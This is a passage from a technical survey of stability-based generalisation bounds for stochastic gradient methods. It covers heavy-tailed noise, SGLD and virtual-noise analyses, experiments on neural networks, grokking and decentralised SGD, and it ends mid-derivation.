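Lei's theorem is useful only if V is finite. Some empirical studies suggest that gradient noise in neural networks has such heavy tails that its variance may be infinite. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, first posted in January 2026, assumes only that the p-th power of the noise has a mean of at most σᵖ, for some p between 1 and 2. The bound becomes

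4ε + C_p σ n^(−(p−1)/p), with C_p between 1 and 3.

The proof splits the noise at a threshold τ. The part below τ has variance of at most τ^(2−p)σᵖ, so averaging reduces it to a typical size of at most √(τ^(2−p)σᵖ/n). The part above τ contributes at most 2σᵖ/τ^(p−1). A larger threshold raises the first term and lowers the second. For p = 1.5, σ = 1 and n = 10,000, their sum is smallest at a threshold of about 2,900, where it is 0.11.

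The paper applies this to clipped SGD, whose updates have bounded length regardless of the noise. The table gives the sampling term (the second term of the bound) for σ = 1 and the guaranteed rate for the population gradient.

| p | Sampling term, n = 10,000 | Sampling term, n = 1 million | Rate for clipped SGD | Extra data to halve the clipped-SGD bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.0010 | n^(−1/12) | 4,096 times |
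| 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.024 | n^(−1/15) | 32,768 times |
| 1.2 | 0.65 | 0.30 | n^(−1/24) | 17 million times |

These rates come from running only about n^(1/3) steps, or 22 for 10,000 examples. Even at p = 2, the rate is slower than Lei's n^(−1/6) for plain SGD. The extension shows that stability arguments can handle infinite variance, but it does not allow longer training.

An October revision of the paper also covers losses with kinks, for which it bounds a weaker quantity, Goldstein stationarity. This is the length of the shortest average of the gradients at nearby points. Lei's earlier theorem for such losses required the empirical and population risks to become convex after adding a suitable quadratic, and the revision drops this condition.

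### When short gradients imply low risk

If the population risk satisfies the PL condition with constant μ, the excess risk is at most ‖∇R(w)‖²/(2μ), so a gradient of order 1/n gives an excess risk of order 1/n². *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate Õ(1/n²)* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove an excess risk as low as order log²(n)/n² with high probability, for losses that are also smooth and Lipschitz. Earlier stability arguments gave a rate of order log(n)/n.

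The faster rate requires the trained model's gradients to be small on new examples too. In Zhu, Li and Liu (2024), the bound on the gradient gap contains the term √(4v log(6/δ)/n), where v is the mean squared gradient of the trained model on a new example and δ is the failure probability. If v stays at 0.01, this term is 0.005 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01. With μ = 0.1, it alone adds 0.00013 to the excess risk bound, an amount that falls only as 1/n. The rate improves to 1/n² when v itself shrinks as 1/n, which happens if the best parameters fit almost all new data. This is close to an exact fit, for which a fixed μ already makes the population risk zero once n exceeds β/μ.

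The constants are also large. The simpler theorem in the preprint includes a stability term of about 38ε log₂(n) log(e/δ). For the exact minimiser with L = β = 1, μ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, ε is 0.002 and this term is about 6, although every gradient has norm at most 1.

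## Noise added to the updates

The previous section's results restrict the loss. Another approach changes the algorithm by adding random noise to every update. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, replaces w by

w − α∇f(w; z) + sξ, with s² = 2ατ.

Here ξ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, one per parameter, so each parameter receives noise of standard deviation s. The temperature τ sets the amount of noise for a given step size. With small steps and a long run, SGLD samples parameters with probability roughly proportional to exp(−R_S(w)/τ). This Gibbs distribution favours low empirical risk more strongly at lower temperatures.

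### Distributions instead of points

*Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "fence-sitting" for the kind of instability seen at the peak of the loss 1 + cos w, where changing one example determines which valley SGD enters. With enough noise, the valley is random, and the probability of entering each one is nearly the same whether or not the example is changed.

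The analysis therefore compares the probability distributions of the two runs' parameters instead of measuring the distance between two points. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q) = E_P[log(P(w)/Q(w))]. It is zero if P and Q are equal and infinite if P can produce outcomes that Q cannot. For two Gaussians with variance s² in every direction and means a distance d apart, the divergence is d²/(2s²).

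Applying the same update to both distributions never increases the KL divergence between them, whatever the shape of the loss. A step on a shared example can still increase the distance between two points by a factor of up to 1 + αβ, but this argument does not depend on that factor.

### The one-step calculation

Suppose the loss is L-Lipschitz and lies between 0 and M.

1. Start both runs at the same w and let both draw the changed example. Their gradients differ by at most 2L, so the means of the next parameters differ by at most 2αL. The KL divergence is at most (2αL)²/(2s²) = 2α²L²/s².
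2. SGD draws the changed example with probability 1/n. On any other draw the two updates are identical. The KL divergence is convex, so averaging over the draw gives at most 2α²L²/(ns²).
3. The divergence between the complete histories of the two runs is the sum of the average one-step divergences, each computed from a common starting point. The final parameters are part of the history, so their divergence is no larger.
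4. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected loss at any test point differs by at most M√(KL/2).

Together these give

ε ≤ ML · √( Σ αₜ²/(n sₜ²) ).

With L = M = 1, a step size of 0.01, s = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.1 after one epoch. The method of Hardt and colleagues gives 0.97 for plain SGD with the same step size and β = 1.

*Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations* (2025) uses a similar calculation but compares each update with one that ignores the data. The one-step divergence is then at most α²/(2s²) times the average squared gradient, so the bound depends on the actual gradients instead of L.

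### Bounds that grow with training time

Step 2 is wasteful when the noise is large compared with the gradient step. The two distributions after a step are mixtures that share all but 1/n of their weight, and the noise hides most of the remaining difference. The one-step divergence is then of order α²L²/(n²s²), and the stability bound becomes about

(ML/n) · √( 2 Σ αₜ²/sₜ² ) = (ML/n) · √( Σ αₜ/τ ).

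In the example, this is 0.0014 after one epoch and 0.014 after 100. Mou and colleagues prove a bound of this order, without assuming smoothness, for bounded losses whose gradients on different examples differ by a bounded amount. If the first k₀ steps are too large for the noise, they add a term 2k₀/n, which comes from the chance of drawing the changed example during those steps.

The bound grows only as the square root of the number of steps T. With a constant step size, it remains useful until T is of order n², and in the example it reaches 1 after about 500,000 epochs.

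They also give a PAC-Bayesian bound, which measures how far the distribution of the trained parameters diverges from one fixed before training. The bound uses the actual gradient lengths, and weight decay makes the influence of early steps fade exponentially. It shrinks at a rate of 1/√n instead of 1/n.

### Bounds that stop growing

The Gibbs distribution does not depend on how long SGLD ran, so a bound that keeps growing with the number of steps seems too pessimistic. *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings* (Farghly and Rebeschini, 2021) removes this growth by showing that the noise can bring two runs closer together.

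The analysis pairs the two runs so that the noise in one mirrors the noise in the other along the line between them. The runs then tend to meet, after which they use the same noise. If the loss pushes distant parameters back towards the origin, a modified average distance between the runs shrinks at every step on shared examples. Steps on the changed example increase it by a limited amount, and the two effects balance, as they do for strongly convex losses.

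Their first theorem covers smooth L-Lipschitz losses with weight decay of strength μ. For batches of m examples, the bound levels off at a constant times m/n + √(αd), where α is the step size and d is the number of parameters. The second term comes from approximating a continuous process by discrete steps. A bound of order 1/n therefore requires α of order 1/(n²d), which is 10⁻¹⁴ for 10,000 examples and a million parameters.

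The constant can also be enormous because it contains the factor exp(2L²(β − μ)/(τμ²)), which is about 10¹⁵⁶ for L = β = 1, μ = 0.1 and τ = 0.5. The factor disappears when μ ≥ β, but the penalised loss is then convex.

Their second theorem replaces the Lipschitz condition with dissipativity, which requires numbers m > 0 and b such that

∇f(w; z)·w ≥ m‖w‖² − b for every w and z.

Here m is a constant in the condition rather than the batch size. The condition implies that all local minima lie within √(b/m) of the origin. The loss 1 + cos w + 0.05w² satisfies it with m = 0.05 and b = 5, so its minima lie within 10 of zero. The two-weight loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² does not satisfy it, because its minimisers extend to infinity. Adding weight decay of strength μ makes this loss satisfy the condition with m = μ and b = 1, but the theorem also requires β-smoothness, which the loss still lacks.

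Under dissipativity and with a fixed batch size, the bound is of order 1/(n√α) + √α, where α is the step size. It is smallest when α is of order 1/n, which gives a bound of order 1/√n. If α is fixed, the bound does not vanish as n grows, and for a given n it becomes infinite as α approaches zero. *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD* (2023) gives a bound that stays finite as α approaches zero and keeps the 1/√n rate.

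Dadi and Cevher (2025), in *Generalization of noisy SGD in unbounded non-convex settings*, compare runs on two independent datasets instead of neighbouring ones. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected generalisation gap is at most √(KL/(2n)), where KL is the average divergence between the two runs. If the divergence stays bounded as training continues, this limit on the gap does too.

They split the noise of each step into two halves:

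- The gradient step and the first half of the noise increase the divergence by at most α/(2τ) times the squared difference between the two gradients.
- The second half multiplies the divergence by K/(K + ατ), which is below 1.

K is the log-Sobolev constant of the parameters' distribution Q, the smallest number for which KL(P‖Q) ≤ (K/2)·E_P‖∇log P − ∇log Q‖² holds for every distribution P. Heavy-tailed distributions have no finite K, and distributions with well-separated peaks have a very large one. If gradients on different examples differ by at most 2L, the increases and reductions balance, and the gap is at most (L/τ)√(K/n) for any number of steps. The step size affects this bound only through K. With L = K = 1, τ = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.02.

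K must still be bounded at every step. Dadi and Cevher do this for smooth dissipative losses, but their bound on K grows as e^(32d), which is about 10¹³⁹ for ten parameters. Their theorem also requires a step size above 31/(32m) and at most m/(2β²). No step size satisfies both, because m cannot exceed β. The lower limit is probably a misprint, since the lemma used to prove the theorem requires only the upper limit.

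Another result drops dissipativity and assumes only that the empirical risk is smooth and bounded below and that its Gibbs distribution has a finite K. The bound is polynomial in d and K, but it includes terms for how far the runs are from the Gibbs distribution. K can still be huge, because it grows roughly as e^(h/τ) when a ridge of height h separates two valleys. For h = 2 and τ = 0.05, this is about 10¹⁷.

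| Analysis | Condition on the loss | Growth with training | Rate in n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | bounded, with bounded gradient differences | square root of the summed step sizes | 1/n |
| Farghly and Rebeschini | Lipschitz and smooth, with weight decay | levels off | 1/n, if α is of order 1/(n²d) |
| Farghly and Rebeschini | dissipative and smooth | levels off | 1/√n, if α is of order 1/n |
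| Dadi and Cevher | dissipative and smooth | levels off | 1/√n |
| Dadi and Cevher | smooth, Gibbs distribution with finite K | levels off | 1/√n |

Huh and Rebeschini (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Label Noise Stochastic Gradient Descent*, add the noise to the training labels instead of the parameters and report a rate of n^(−2/3). But their main condition implies that the loss on every batch is strongly convex with some constant a/2, which forces β ≥ a/2. They also assume β < a/2, so no loss satisfies the theorem's assumptions as stated.

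### Noise that exists only in the proof

Noise can also be added only in the proof, leaving the algorithm unchanged. In a 2021 construction by Neu and co-authors, the proof studies the SGD parameters wₜ plus the sum of t Gaussian vectors. The analysis bounds the generalisation gap at these noisy parameters, then adds a bound on how much the gap changes when the noise is removed.

For losses between 0 and 1, the generalisation gap at the noisy parameters is at most √(I/(2n)), where n is the number of training examples and I is the mutual information between the noisy parameters and the training set. This mutual information is the average KL divergence between the distribution of the noisy parameters given the training set and their overall distribution. A bound for the original parameters must also account for how much the noise changes the loss. For noise of variance v per parameter, this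 change is about v/2 times the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions.

This penalty can be large because the imaginary noise accumulates. Suppose SGD makes one pass over 10,000 examples with a step size of 0.01, and each single-example gradient differs from the population gradient by a vector of length 1. With noise of standard deviation σ per step, the information term is 0.005/σ. The accumulated variance is 10,000σ², so the sensitivity term is about 5,000σ² times the trace. Even if the trace is only 1, the sum of the two terms is at least 0.94, which it reaches when σ is about 0.008.

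Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning*, add fresh noise to each real iterate and do not carry it forward. Their flatness term then depends only on the last noise vector. For losses of size at most M, they state the bound

flatness term + (MG/n) · √( 2 Σ αₜ²/σₜ² ),

where G limits the difference between gradients on different examples. If the number of steps is fixed, choosing σ of order n^(−1/3) gives a rate of n^(−2/3). For a fixed number of epochs and a constant step size, the same formula gives at best n^(−1/3).

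The bound cannot hold as stated. Suppose the examples are unit vectors z in random directions, with far more dimensions than examples, so that they are almost perpendicular. Let the loss be −z·w, levelling off smoothly as it nears ±1. After 50 shuffled epochs with a step size of 0.01, starting from zero, the loss is about −0.5 on every training example and about 0 on new ones, so the generalisation gap is about 0.5. For n = 10,000 and σ = 0.1, the flatness term is almost zero because the loss is linear over the range SGD reaches, and the other term is at most 0.02. The bound fails because the noise is discarded after each step, so it cannot hide the differences that earlier steps have built up.

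*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) keeps the accumulated noise but lets its shape depend on earlier steps of the run. The proof can then use more noise in flat directions and less in sharp ones. The bound still has a sensitivity term for the final parameters, and it gains a new penalty because the shape of the noise itself carries information about the data.

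This new term is the KL divergence between the noise used and a reference noise that must not depend on the training set in the same way. It is zero if the noise's shape is fixed in advance, but otherwise it adds up over parameters. With a million parameters, a 10% mismatch in variance at a single step adds about 2,300 to the divergence. By the formula √(I/(2n)), this alone gives a bound of 0.15 for 50,000 examples. Partohaghighi does not claim uniform stability, and the result bounds only the expected gap.

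### Do the results transfer to ordinary training?

Bounds for SGLD become infinite as the noise level s approaches zero, so they give no bound for plain SGD. The exponential lower bound for constant steps also rules out a general noise-free version of these bounds. SGD's own randomness cannot replace the added noise, because from a fixed starting point SGD can reach only finitely many parameter vectors in T steps. Replacing one training example usually changes some of these vectors, which makes the KL divergence between the two output distributions infinite.

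Noise large enough for a good bound can also prevent a network from training. Near a minimum that curves upward in d directions, SGLD settles at an average empirical risk about τd/2 above the minimum. With 10,000 parameters and the temperature τ = 0.5 from the example, this quadratic estimate gives an excess of 2,500, so SGLD would not stay near the minimum. Limiting the excess to 0.1 requires τ = 0.00002. With a step size of 0.01, the bound from the one-step calculation is then 15.8 after one epoch, which is uninformative because the losses cannot exceed 1.

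Smaller steps recover a useful bound at this temperature. The 1/n version applies once the step size is about 3,000 times smaller, and it then gives roughly 0.2 for the same sum of step sizes, but reaching that sum takes about 3,000 epochs instead of one.

Adding noise is still worthwhile when the goal is differential privacy, and the bounds apply directly in that case. However, a privacy guarantee does not imply an accuracy guarantee. *Statistical and Privacy Guarantees for Deep M-Regression via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2026) proves both for SGLD with clipped gradients, but the accuracy rate requires extra conditions on the accumulated gradients and the remaining optimisation error. The paper does not show that these conditions hold at the noise level required for privacy.

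## What experiments on neural networks show

Hardt and colleagues also measured how far two training runs drift apart. They removed one random example from a training set and called the rest S. To make S′, they replaced a random example in S with the removed one. They then trained the same network on S and S′ with the same random seed. Every 100 updates they recorded the Euclidean distance between the two networks' parameters, layer by layer, and once per epoch they recorded the training and test errors.

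### The 2016 twin runs

| Data | Network | Training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer | batches of 60 |
| CIFAR-10 | three convolutional layers, each followed by pooling | constant step sizes, no regularisation or data augmentation |
| ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes | AlexNet, a standard image network | augmentation, regularisation and dropout |
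| Penn Treebank, 929,000 words of training text | two-layer LSTM, a recurrent network that predicts the next word | batches of 20, no dropout |

Halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap, most clearly on CIFAR-10. This held for both classification error and cross-entropy, the loss used in training. The convex bound also halves when the step size is halved, but the 2016 non-convex theorem does not cover constant steps. A smaller step also trains a network less in the same number of epochs, and a network that has learned little has a small gap. The finding is therefore no reason to expect smaller steps to lower test error.

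The distance between the twin networks, trained on datasets that differ in one example, grew more slowly than the number of updates, even where the proof allows exponential growth. Hardt and colleagues concluded that their bounds are pessimistic. The distance and the generalisation gap tended to rise together, and on MNIST, replacing cross-entropy with a squared loss made both somewhat smaller. But both grow with training time and step size, so they could rise together even if neither affected the other.

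With AlexNet, the networks ended up much closer together when the swapped example came at the end of each epoch than when it came at the beginning, which fits the waiting period in the non-convex proof. Hardt and colleagues also trained AlexNet in several sizes, without data augmentation to exaggerate overfitting. Model size affected the generalisation gap much less than step size did, as one would expect from bounds that do not depend on the number of parameters.

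Swapping a random training example cannot estimate uniform stability, which depends on the worst pair of datasets and the worst test point. Requiring the parameters to stay close is also stricter than generalisation needs, as Hardt and colleagues point out. Comparing runs that share a random seed is stricter still, because uniform stability compares losses averaged over all seeds. The two runs could end far apart for every seed while their average losses stay almost equal.

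### Small nudges at the start of training

When two training runs differ in a single example, that example slightly perturbs one update to the weights. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied such perturbations directly in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, perturbed the copy slightly, and trained both to the end with identical batches.

Changing a single initial weight in one of two copies of ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, was enough to make them reach different solutions when trained on CIFAR-10. The evidence was a loss barrier, meaning that training loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Reordering the units of one network to match the other did not remove the barrier, so the copies had probably learned different functions.

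The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, which agrees with the 2016 result. But the curves for different perturbation sizes were nearly indistinguishable. If small and larger perturbations lead to about the same final distance, that distance mostly reflects the network's general sensitivity, not the influence of a particular example. The 2016 design has no control pair trained on identical data with one weight altered, which could separate the two effects. Kwok and colleagues also chose training lengths at which their networks reach similar training and test performance, so a large distance between copies is compatible with an unchanged test error.

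Sensitivity fell quickly during training. The same perturbations produced much lower barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through, which is half an epoch in a 100-epoch run. This only partly supports the idea of a waiting period, because under shuffling SGD reaches the changed example within the first half epoch in half of all runs.

Weight decay made the networks more sensitive to small perturbations, although Hardt and colleagues had argued in 2016 that it promotes stability. Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each parameter, also increased sensitivity. Larger batches, a longer warm-up of the step size, and wider, shallower networks reduced it. Combining a longer warm-up with a wider, shallower network still did not remove the barriers that early perturbations cause.

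### Random labels

The random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues, who included Hardt and Recht from the stability paper, is the best-known objection to uniform stability as an explanation for deep learning. Zhang and colleagues argue that uniform stability is a property of the algorithm alone. It covers every possible training set, including sets with random labels, so its value doesn't depend on the actual labels.

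If training is ε-uniformly stable, the expected generalisation gap is at most ε on any data distribution, including one with random labels. In their experiment with random labels on CIFAR-10, the gap in classification error was 0.90. If that run was typical, ε is at least 0.90 for this network, training procedure and sample size. With the true labels the gap was 0.14, so a bound based on uniform stability is at least six times the actual gap and nearly as large as an error rate can be.

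The objection applies only to training that lasts long enough to fit random labels. With shorter training, the gap on random labels is also small, and a small ε remains possible. In the experiments, the network began to fit the random labels only after several passes over the data. It then converged quickly, and needed only a small constant factor more time in total than with the true labels. This leaves only a narrow range of training times that are long enough to learn the real task but too short to memorise noise. On ImageNet, a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on more than a million random labels without any change to the training settings.

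*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, for overparameterised models, a bound that ignores both the algorithm and the data distribution cannot be tight in all cases. For bounds that take the algorithm into account, there is a trade-off between how well the algorithm learns and how accurately any bound can estimate its population risk.

Kuzborskij and Lampert cite the random-label paper as a reason to replace uniform stability with on-average stability. On-average stability equals the expected generalisation gap, so it is large for random labels and small for true ones, but it is hard to bound without measuring the gap. Their non-convex theorem depends on the labels partly through the population risk of the trained model, but its strict limit on c makes this dependence tiny. With β = 1 and 10,000 steps, replacing a risk of 0.90 with 0.14 lowers the bound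 by about 0.1%. The theorem also covers only a single pass over the data, before a network has memorised random labels.

Bounds that add up the training losses, such as those of Lei and Ying and of Taheri and colleagues, depend more strongly on the labels, because the loss stays high for longer when the labels are random. These bounds require a convex loss, very small steps or an extremely wide network.

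### Longer training with large batches

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) studied why networks trained with large batches did worse on new data. They suspected the cause was too few updates, because with the number of epochs fixed, a batch of 4,096 instead of 128 means 32 times fewer updates. Their title, *Train longer, generalize better*, deliberately reverses Hardt, Recht and Singer's *Train faster, generalize better* (2016).

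They tested this by changing three things in turn. They multiplied the step size by √32, or about 5.7. They computed the statistics for batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, on small groups of 128 examples. They trained for 32 times as many epochs, which restored the original number of updates. The table shows the results for ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10. The third column, derived from these settings, is the sum of the step sizes relative to the first row. The convex stability bound is proportional to this sum.

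| Training | Epochs, relative | Sum of step sizes, relative | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 1 | 1 | 92.83% |
| Batches of 4,096, same step sizes | 1 | 0.03 | 86.10% |
| Larger steps, small-group normalisation | 1 | 0.18 | 90.50% |
| The same, 32 times as many epochs | 32 | 5.7 | 93.07% |

Validation accuracy rose with the quantity that makes the stability bound worse, so minimising the bound would have led to the worst network in the table. This is consistent with the bound, because validation accuracy depends on how well the network fits the training data as well as on the generalisation gap.

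Hoffer and colleagues also found that networks kept improving during a long phase at a high step size, even after the validation error had stopped changing. The benefit appeared when they reduced the step size and the validation error dropped sharply. During the long phase, the distance of the weights from their starting point grew only as the logarithm of the number of updates. Two runs from the same starting point cannot be further apart than the sum of their distances from it, so their separation also grows at most logarithmically in this phase. This is consistent with the slow growth in the twin runs.

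### Delayed generalisation

The benefit of long training is more extreme in grokking, where a network fits its training data perfectly, performs poorly on new data for a long time, and then learns to generalise almost perfectly. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) traces the first report to 2022 work by Power and co-authors on tasks such as modular arithmetic, where the answer is the remainder after division by a fixed number.

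Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that the same stages occur in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. A delay can arise when a linear model has more parameters than examples, because the training loss then does not depend on some directions of w, and only weight decay shrinks the starting values in those directions. With a step size of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.001, those values take about 6,900 steps to halve. In a direction where the training loss has curvature 1, the error shrinks by a factor of more than 10,000 in the first 100 steps. The model therefore fits the training data early, but the remaining starting values make its predictions on new data worse for much longer.

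Xu and colleagues bound the length of the grokking delay in terms of the training settings, and show that tuning these settings can lengthen or remove it. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) attributes the delay in a simple model to the combined effect of the starting point, signal strength, regularisation and the ratio of examples to dimensions, and finds that grokking can occur without weight decay.

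Grokking is consistent with an upper bound that grows with training time. When the network has memorised its training set but performs at chance on new data, the generalisation gap is close to its maximum, so any valid bound must be at least that large. The gap later falls while the bound stays high or keeps rising. In ridge regression the loss is strongly convex, and the 2016 bound for such losses does not grow with training time. This bound must still be at least as large as the gap during the long plateau, so it cannot reflect the later improvement.

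The slogan "train faster, generalize better" does not hold when a network begins to generalise only long after it has fitted its training data. Stopping such a network as soon as it fits the data shortens training, but it then generalises far worse than if training had continued.

It is doubtful that grokking matters often in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it appears mostly on small algorithmic datasets. The paper adds that researchers had produced it on other kinds of data by greatly increasing the size of the initial weights, and that attempts to observe it in realistic training had failed. The large-batch results are better evidence that longer training can help ordinary networks.

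### Training without random batches

The 2016 non-convex argument relies on SGD typically taking several steps before it uses the one example that differs between two training sets. Full-batch gradient descent uses every example at every step, so the argument gives it no guarantee. Hardt and colleagues added that others had observed poor generalisation from full-batch gradient descent in practice.

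In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 training images in each update. They found that better tuning removes most of the gap in test accuracy between this full-batch training and SGD.

| Training | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
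| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Ten times as many epochs, slower warm-up | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Earlier analyses had shown that, with steps of finite size, SGD behaves roughly as if its loss included a small penalty on the squared gradient of each batch. To replace this effect, Geiping and colleagues added the penalty explicitly, computing it over fixed blocks of 32 images. Adding the same penalty to ordinary SGD barely changed its accuracy, which suggests that SGD already had the benefit.

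These runs still flipped and cropped the images at random. To remove that randomness too, Geiping and colleagues generated ten altered copies of every image before training and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same enlarged dataset. Adding noise to the full-batch gradient could not replace the other changes. Additive noise lowered the accuracy of untuned full-batch training from 75.42% to 61.41%, and multiplicative noise raised it only to 79.25%.

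The experiment compares accuracies and does not train on neighbouring datasets, but it still bears on stability because the expected generalisation gap equals on-average stability exactly. With clipping, full-batch training reached a training loss similar to that of SGD, and with the penalty it also matched SGD's accuracy on new images. Its on-average stability must then be about as good, although the changed example takes part in every update. A network can therefore generalise well without a waiting period before the changed example is first used, even if the 2016 proof needs one.

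The same experiments support the theorists' practice of analysing sampling with replacement. SGD reached 95.70% accuracy both with replacement and with a new shuffle every epoch. Reusing one fixed order gave 95.25%, and Geiping and colleagues attribute the difference to batch normalisation.

### Bound values on real networks

Few experiments compare a stability bound with a measured generalisation gap. Kuzborskij and Lampert did so on MNIST, using step sizes of 0.001/t. With their constants (L ≈ 79 and β ≈ 1,692), the 2016 non-convex bound depends heavily on that choice of step size. The table assumes one epoch of 60,000 examples and losses between 0 and 1.

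| Step size at step t | Sum of step sizes | 2016 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001/t | 0.012 | 0.068 |
| 0.01/t | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| 0.1/t | 1.2 | 0.98 |

The bound is informative in the first row, but the step sizes there sum to only about 0.01, whereas a constant step size of 0.01 would give a sum of 600. By the second row, most of the bound comes from the probability that SGD has already drawn the changed example.

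*Mutual Information Free Topological Generalization Bounds via Stability* (Tuci, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) measures the stability of the whole path that training takes through parameter space. An algorithm is trajectory-stable with parameter b if, for every point on the path from one dataset, the path from another dataset has a point with nearly the same loss. The average difference in loss can be at most b times the number of examples that differ between the datasets.

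One study tested a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on subsets of 100 to 10,000 images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. The researchers replaced 50 training images, retrained the network, and matched each point on the original training path to the point on the new path with the most similar losses. The largest remaining difference in loss shrank as the training set grew, and was smaller when the runs started from a fully trained network than when they started from random weights.

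The result is encouraging because it concerns a modern network with a non-convex loss, but the conditions were mild. The step size was one millionth, and Adam typically changes each weight by no more than about the step size per update. Over the 5,000 updates that Tuci and colleagues analyse, a weight would therefore move by about 0.005 at most. Matching each point to its closest counterpart also hides differences in timing between the two runs. The 50 replaced images are half of the smallest training set but only 0.5% of the largest.

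Their theorem turns trajectory stability into a bound on the largest gap anywhere along the path. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected value of this gap is at most

b^(1/3) · (4 + 2·E√(2 log(1 + 4L√n·Λ))),

where Λ is the total length of the shortest tree that connects all the points on the path. With L = Λ = 1, n = 10,000 and b = 1/n, this is 0.51. Apart from the logarithm, halving it takes eight times as much data.

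The weak point is that b may not be of order 1/n, and Tuci and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to quantify in general. Their proof that ordinary parameter stability implies trajectory stability sums the distance between the runs over every step. In the running convex example, with a step size of 0.01 and one epoch of 10,000 examples, that sum gives b = 100.

Another recent design replaces the entire training set. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) describes training five ReLU networks from the same initial weights on separate sets of 10,000 MNIST images, until each exceeds 99% training accuracy. It compares the outputs of matching parts of the networks on test images. This avoids the difficulty of detecting a single example's effect, but it measures how much the learned function depends on the whole sample. This dependence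 can be large even when each example has little influence.

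## Decentralised SGD and the effect of the communication graph

The results so far concern a single set of parameters, whereas decentralised SGD (D-SGD) keeps a copy on each of several machines. Each machine trains on its own share of the data and averages its parameters with those of its neighbours in a communication graph, so no central server has to handle all the traffic. Researchers have disagreed about whether a sparse graph makes training less stable and widens the generalisation gap.

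### The algorithm and the graph

Suppose m machines hold n examples each, all drawn from the same distribution, so the whole training set has mn examples. Machine k has parameters w_k. A mixing matrix P gives the weight P_kl that machine k puts on the parameters of machine l. The weight is zero if the two are not linked, and every row and column of P sums to 1. At each step, every machine k does the following:

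1. It draws one of its n examples at random and computes the gradient at w_k.
2. It replaces w_k with the weighted average Σ_l P_kl w_l of its own and its neighbours' parameters.
3. It subtracts the step size α times the gradient from step 1.

Machines can either compute gradients and exchange parameters at the same time (the parallel order) or take their gradient steps before averaging parameters (the gradient-first order). Both orders converge at the same rate on the training loss (Le Bars, Bellet and colleagues, 2024, *Improved Stability and Generalization Guarantees of the Decentralized SGD Algorithm*).

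How fast the machines agree depends on λ, the second-largest eigenvalue of P in absolute value. Without new gradients, each averaging round multiplies the disagreement between machines by at most λ. The spectral gap is 1 − λ. In a complete graph with equal weights, one round gives all machines the same parameters, so λ = 0. In a ring of m machines where each gives weight ⅓ to itself and to each of its two neighbours, the spectral gap shrinks as 1/m².

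| Graph | λ | Spectral gap | Rounds to cut disagreement tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, any size | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring of 10 | 0.873 | 0.127 | 17 |
| Ring of 50 | 0.9947 | 0.0053 | 440 |
| Ring of 100 | 0.9987 | 0.0013 | 1,750 |

### How the changed example spreads

Two training runs use neighbouring datasets, which differ only in one example on machine j. Let δ_k be the distance between machine k's parameters in the two runs.

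Averaging spreads a difference across machines without increasing its total. Suppose δ is 1 on one machine in a ring of ten and 0 on the others. After one round, δ is at most ⅓ on that machine and on each of its two neighbours. After two rounds, it is at most 3/9 on the original machine, 2/9 on each neighbour and 1/9 on each machine two steps away. After many rounds, it is at most about 0.1 on every machine.

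For the gradient-first order, the convex proof of Hardt and colleagues carries over almost directly, because each machine takes an ordinary gradient step and averaging cannot increase the total distance. *Graph-Dependent Implicit Regularisation for Distributed Stochastic Subgradient Descent* (Richards and Rebeschini, 2018) uses this argument to derive a bound on the generalisation gap that does not depend on the graph. The parallel order is harder, because each machine applies a gradient computed at its old parameters to the new average. Le Bars and colleagues solved this by regrouping the update.

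1. Write the new parameters of machine k as P_kk · [w_k − (α/P_kk)∇f(w_k; z)] plus the contributions P_kl w_l of its neighbours. The bracket is an ordinary gradient step of size α/P_kk.
2. For a convex β-smooth loss, that step is non-expansive if α ≤ 2P_kk/β. On shared examples, the new δ_k is therefore at most Σ_l P_kl δ_l.
3. Machine j draws the changed example with probability 1/n. When it does, δ_j grows by at most an extra 2αL.
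4. Averaging passes on a share of this growth to machine k. The share from step t is the (k, j) entry of the matrix power P^(T−t), so the average of δ_k after T steps is at most (2L/n) Σ αₜ (P^(T−t))_kj.
5. Average over the machine j that holds the changed example. The rows of P^(T−t) also sum to 1, which leaves a factor of 1/m.

Multiplying by L gives a bound on the expected generalisation gap of every machine's model:

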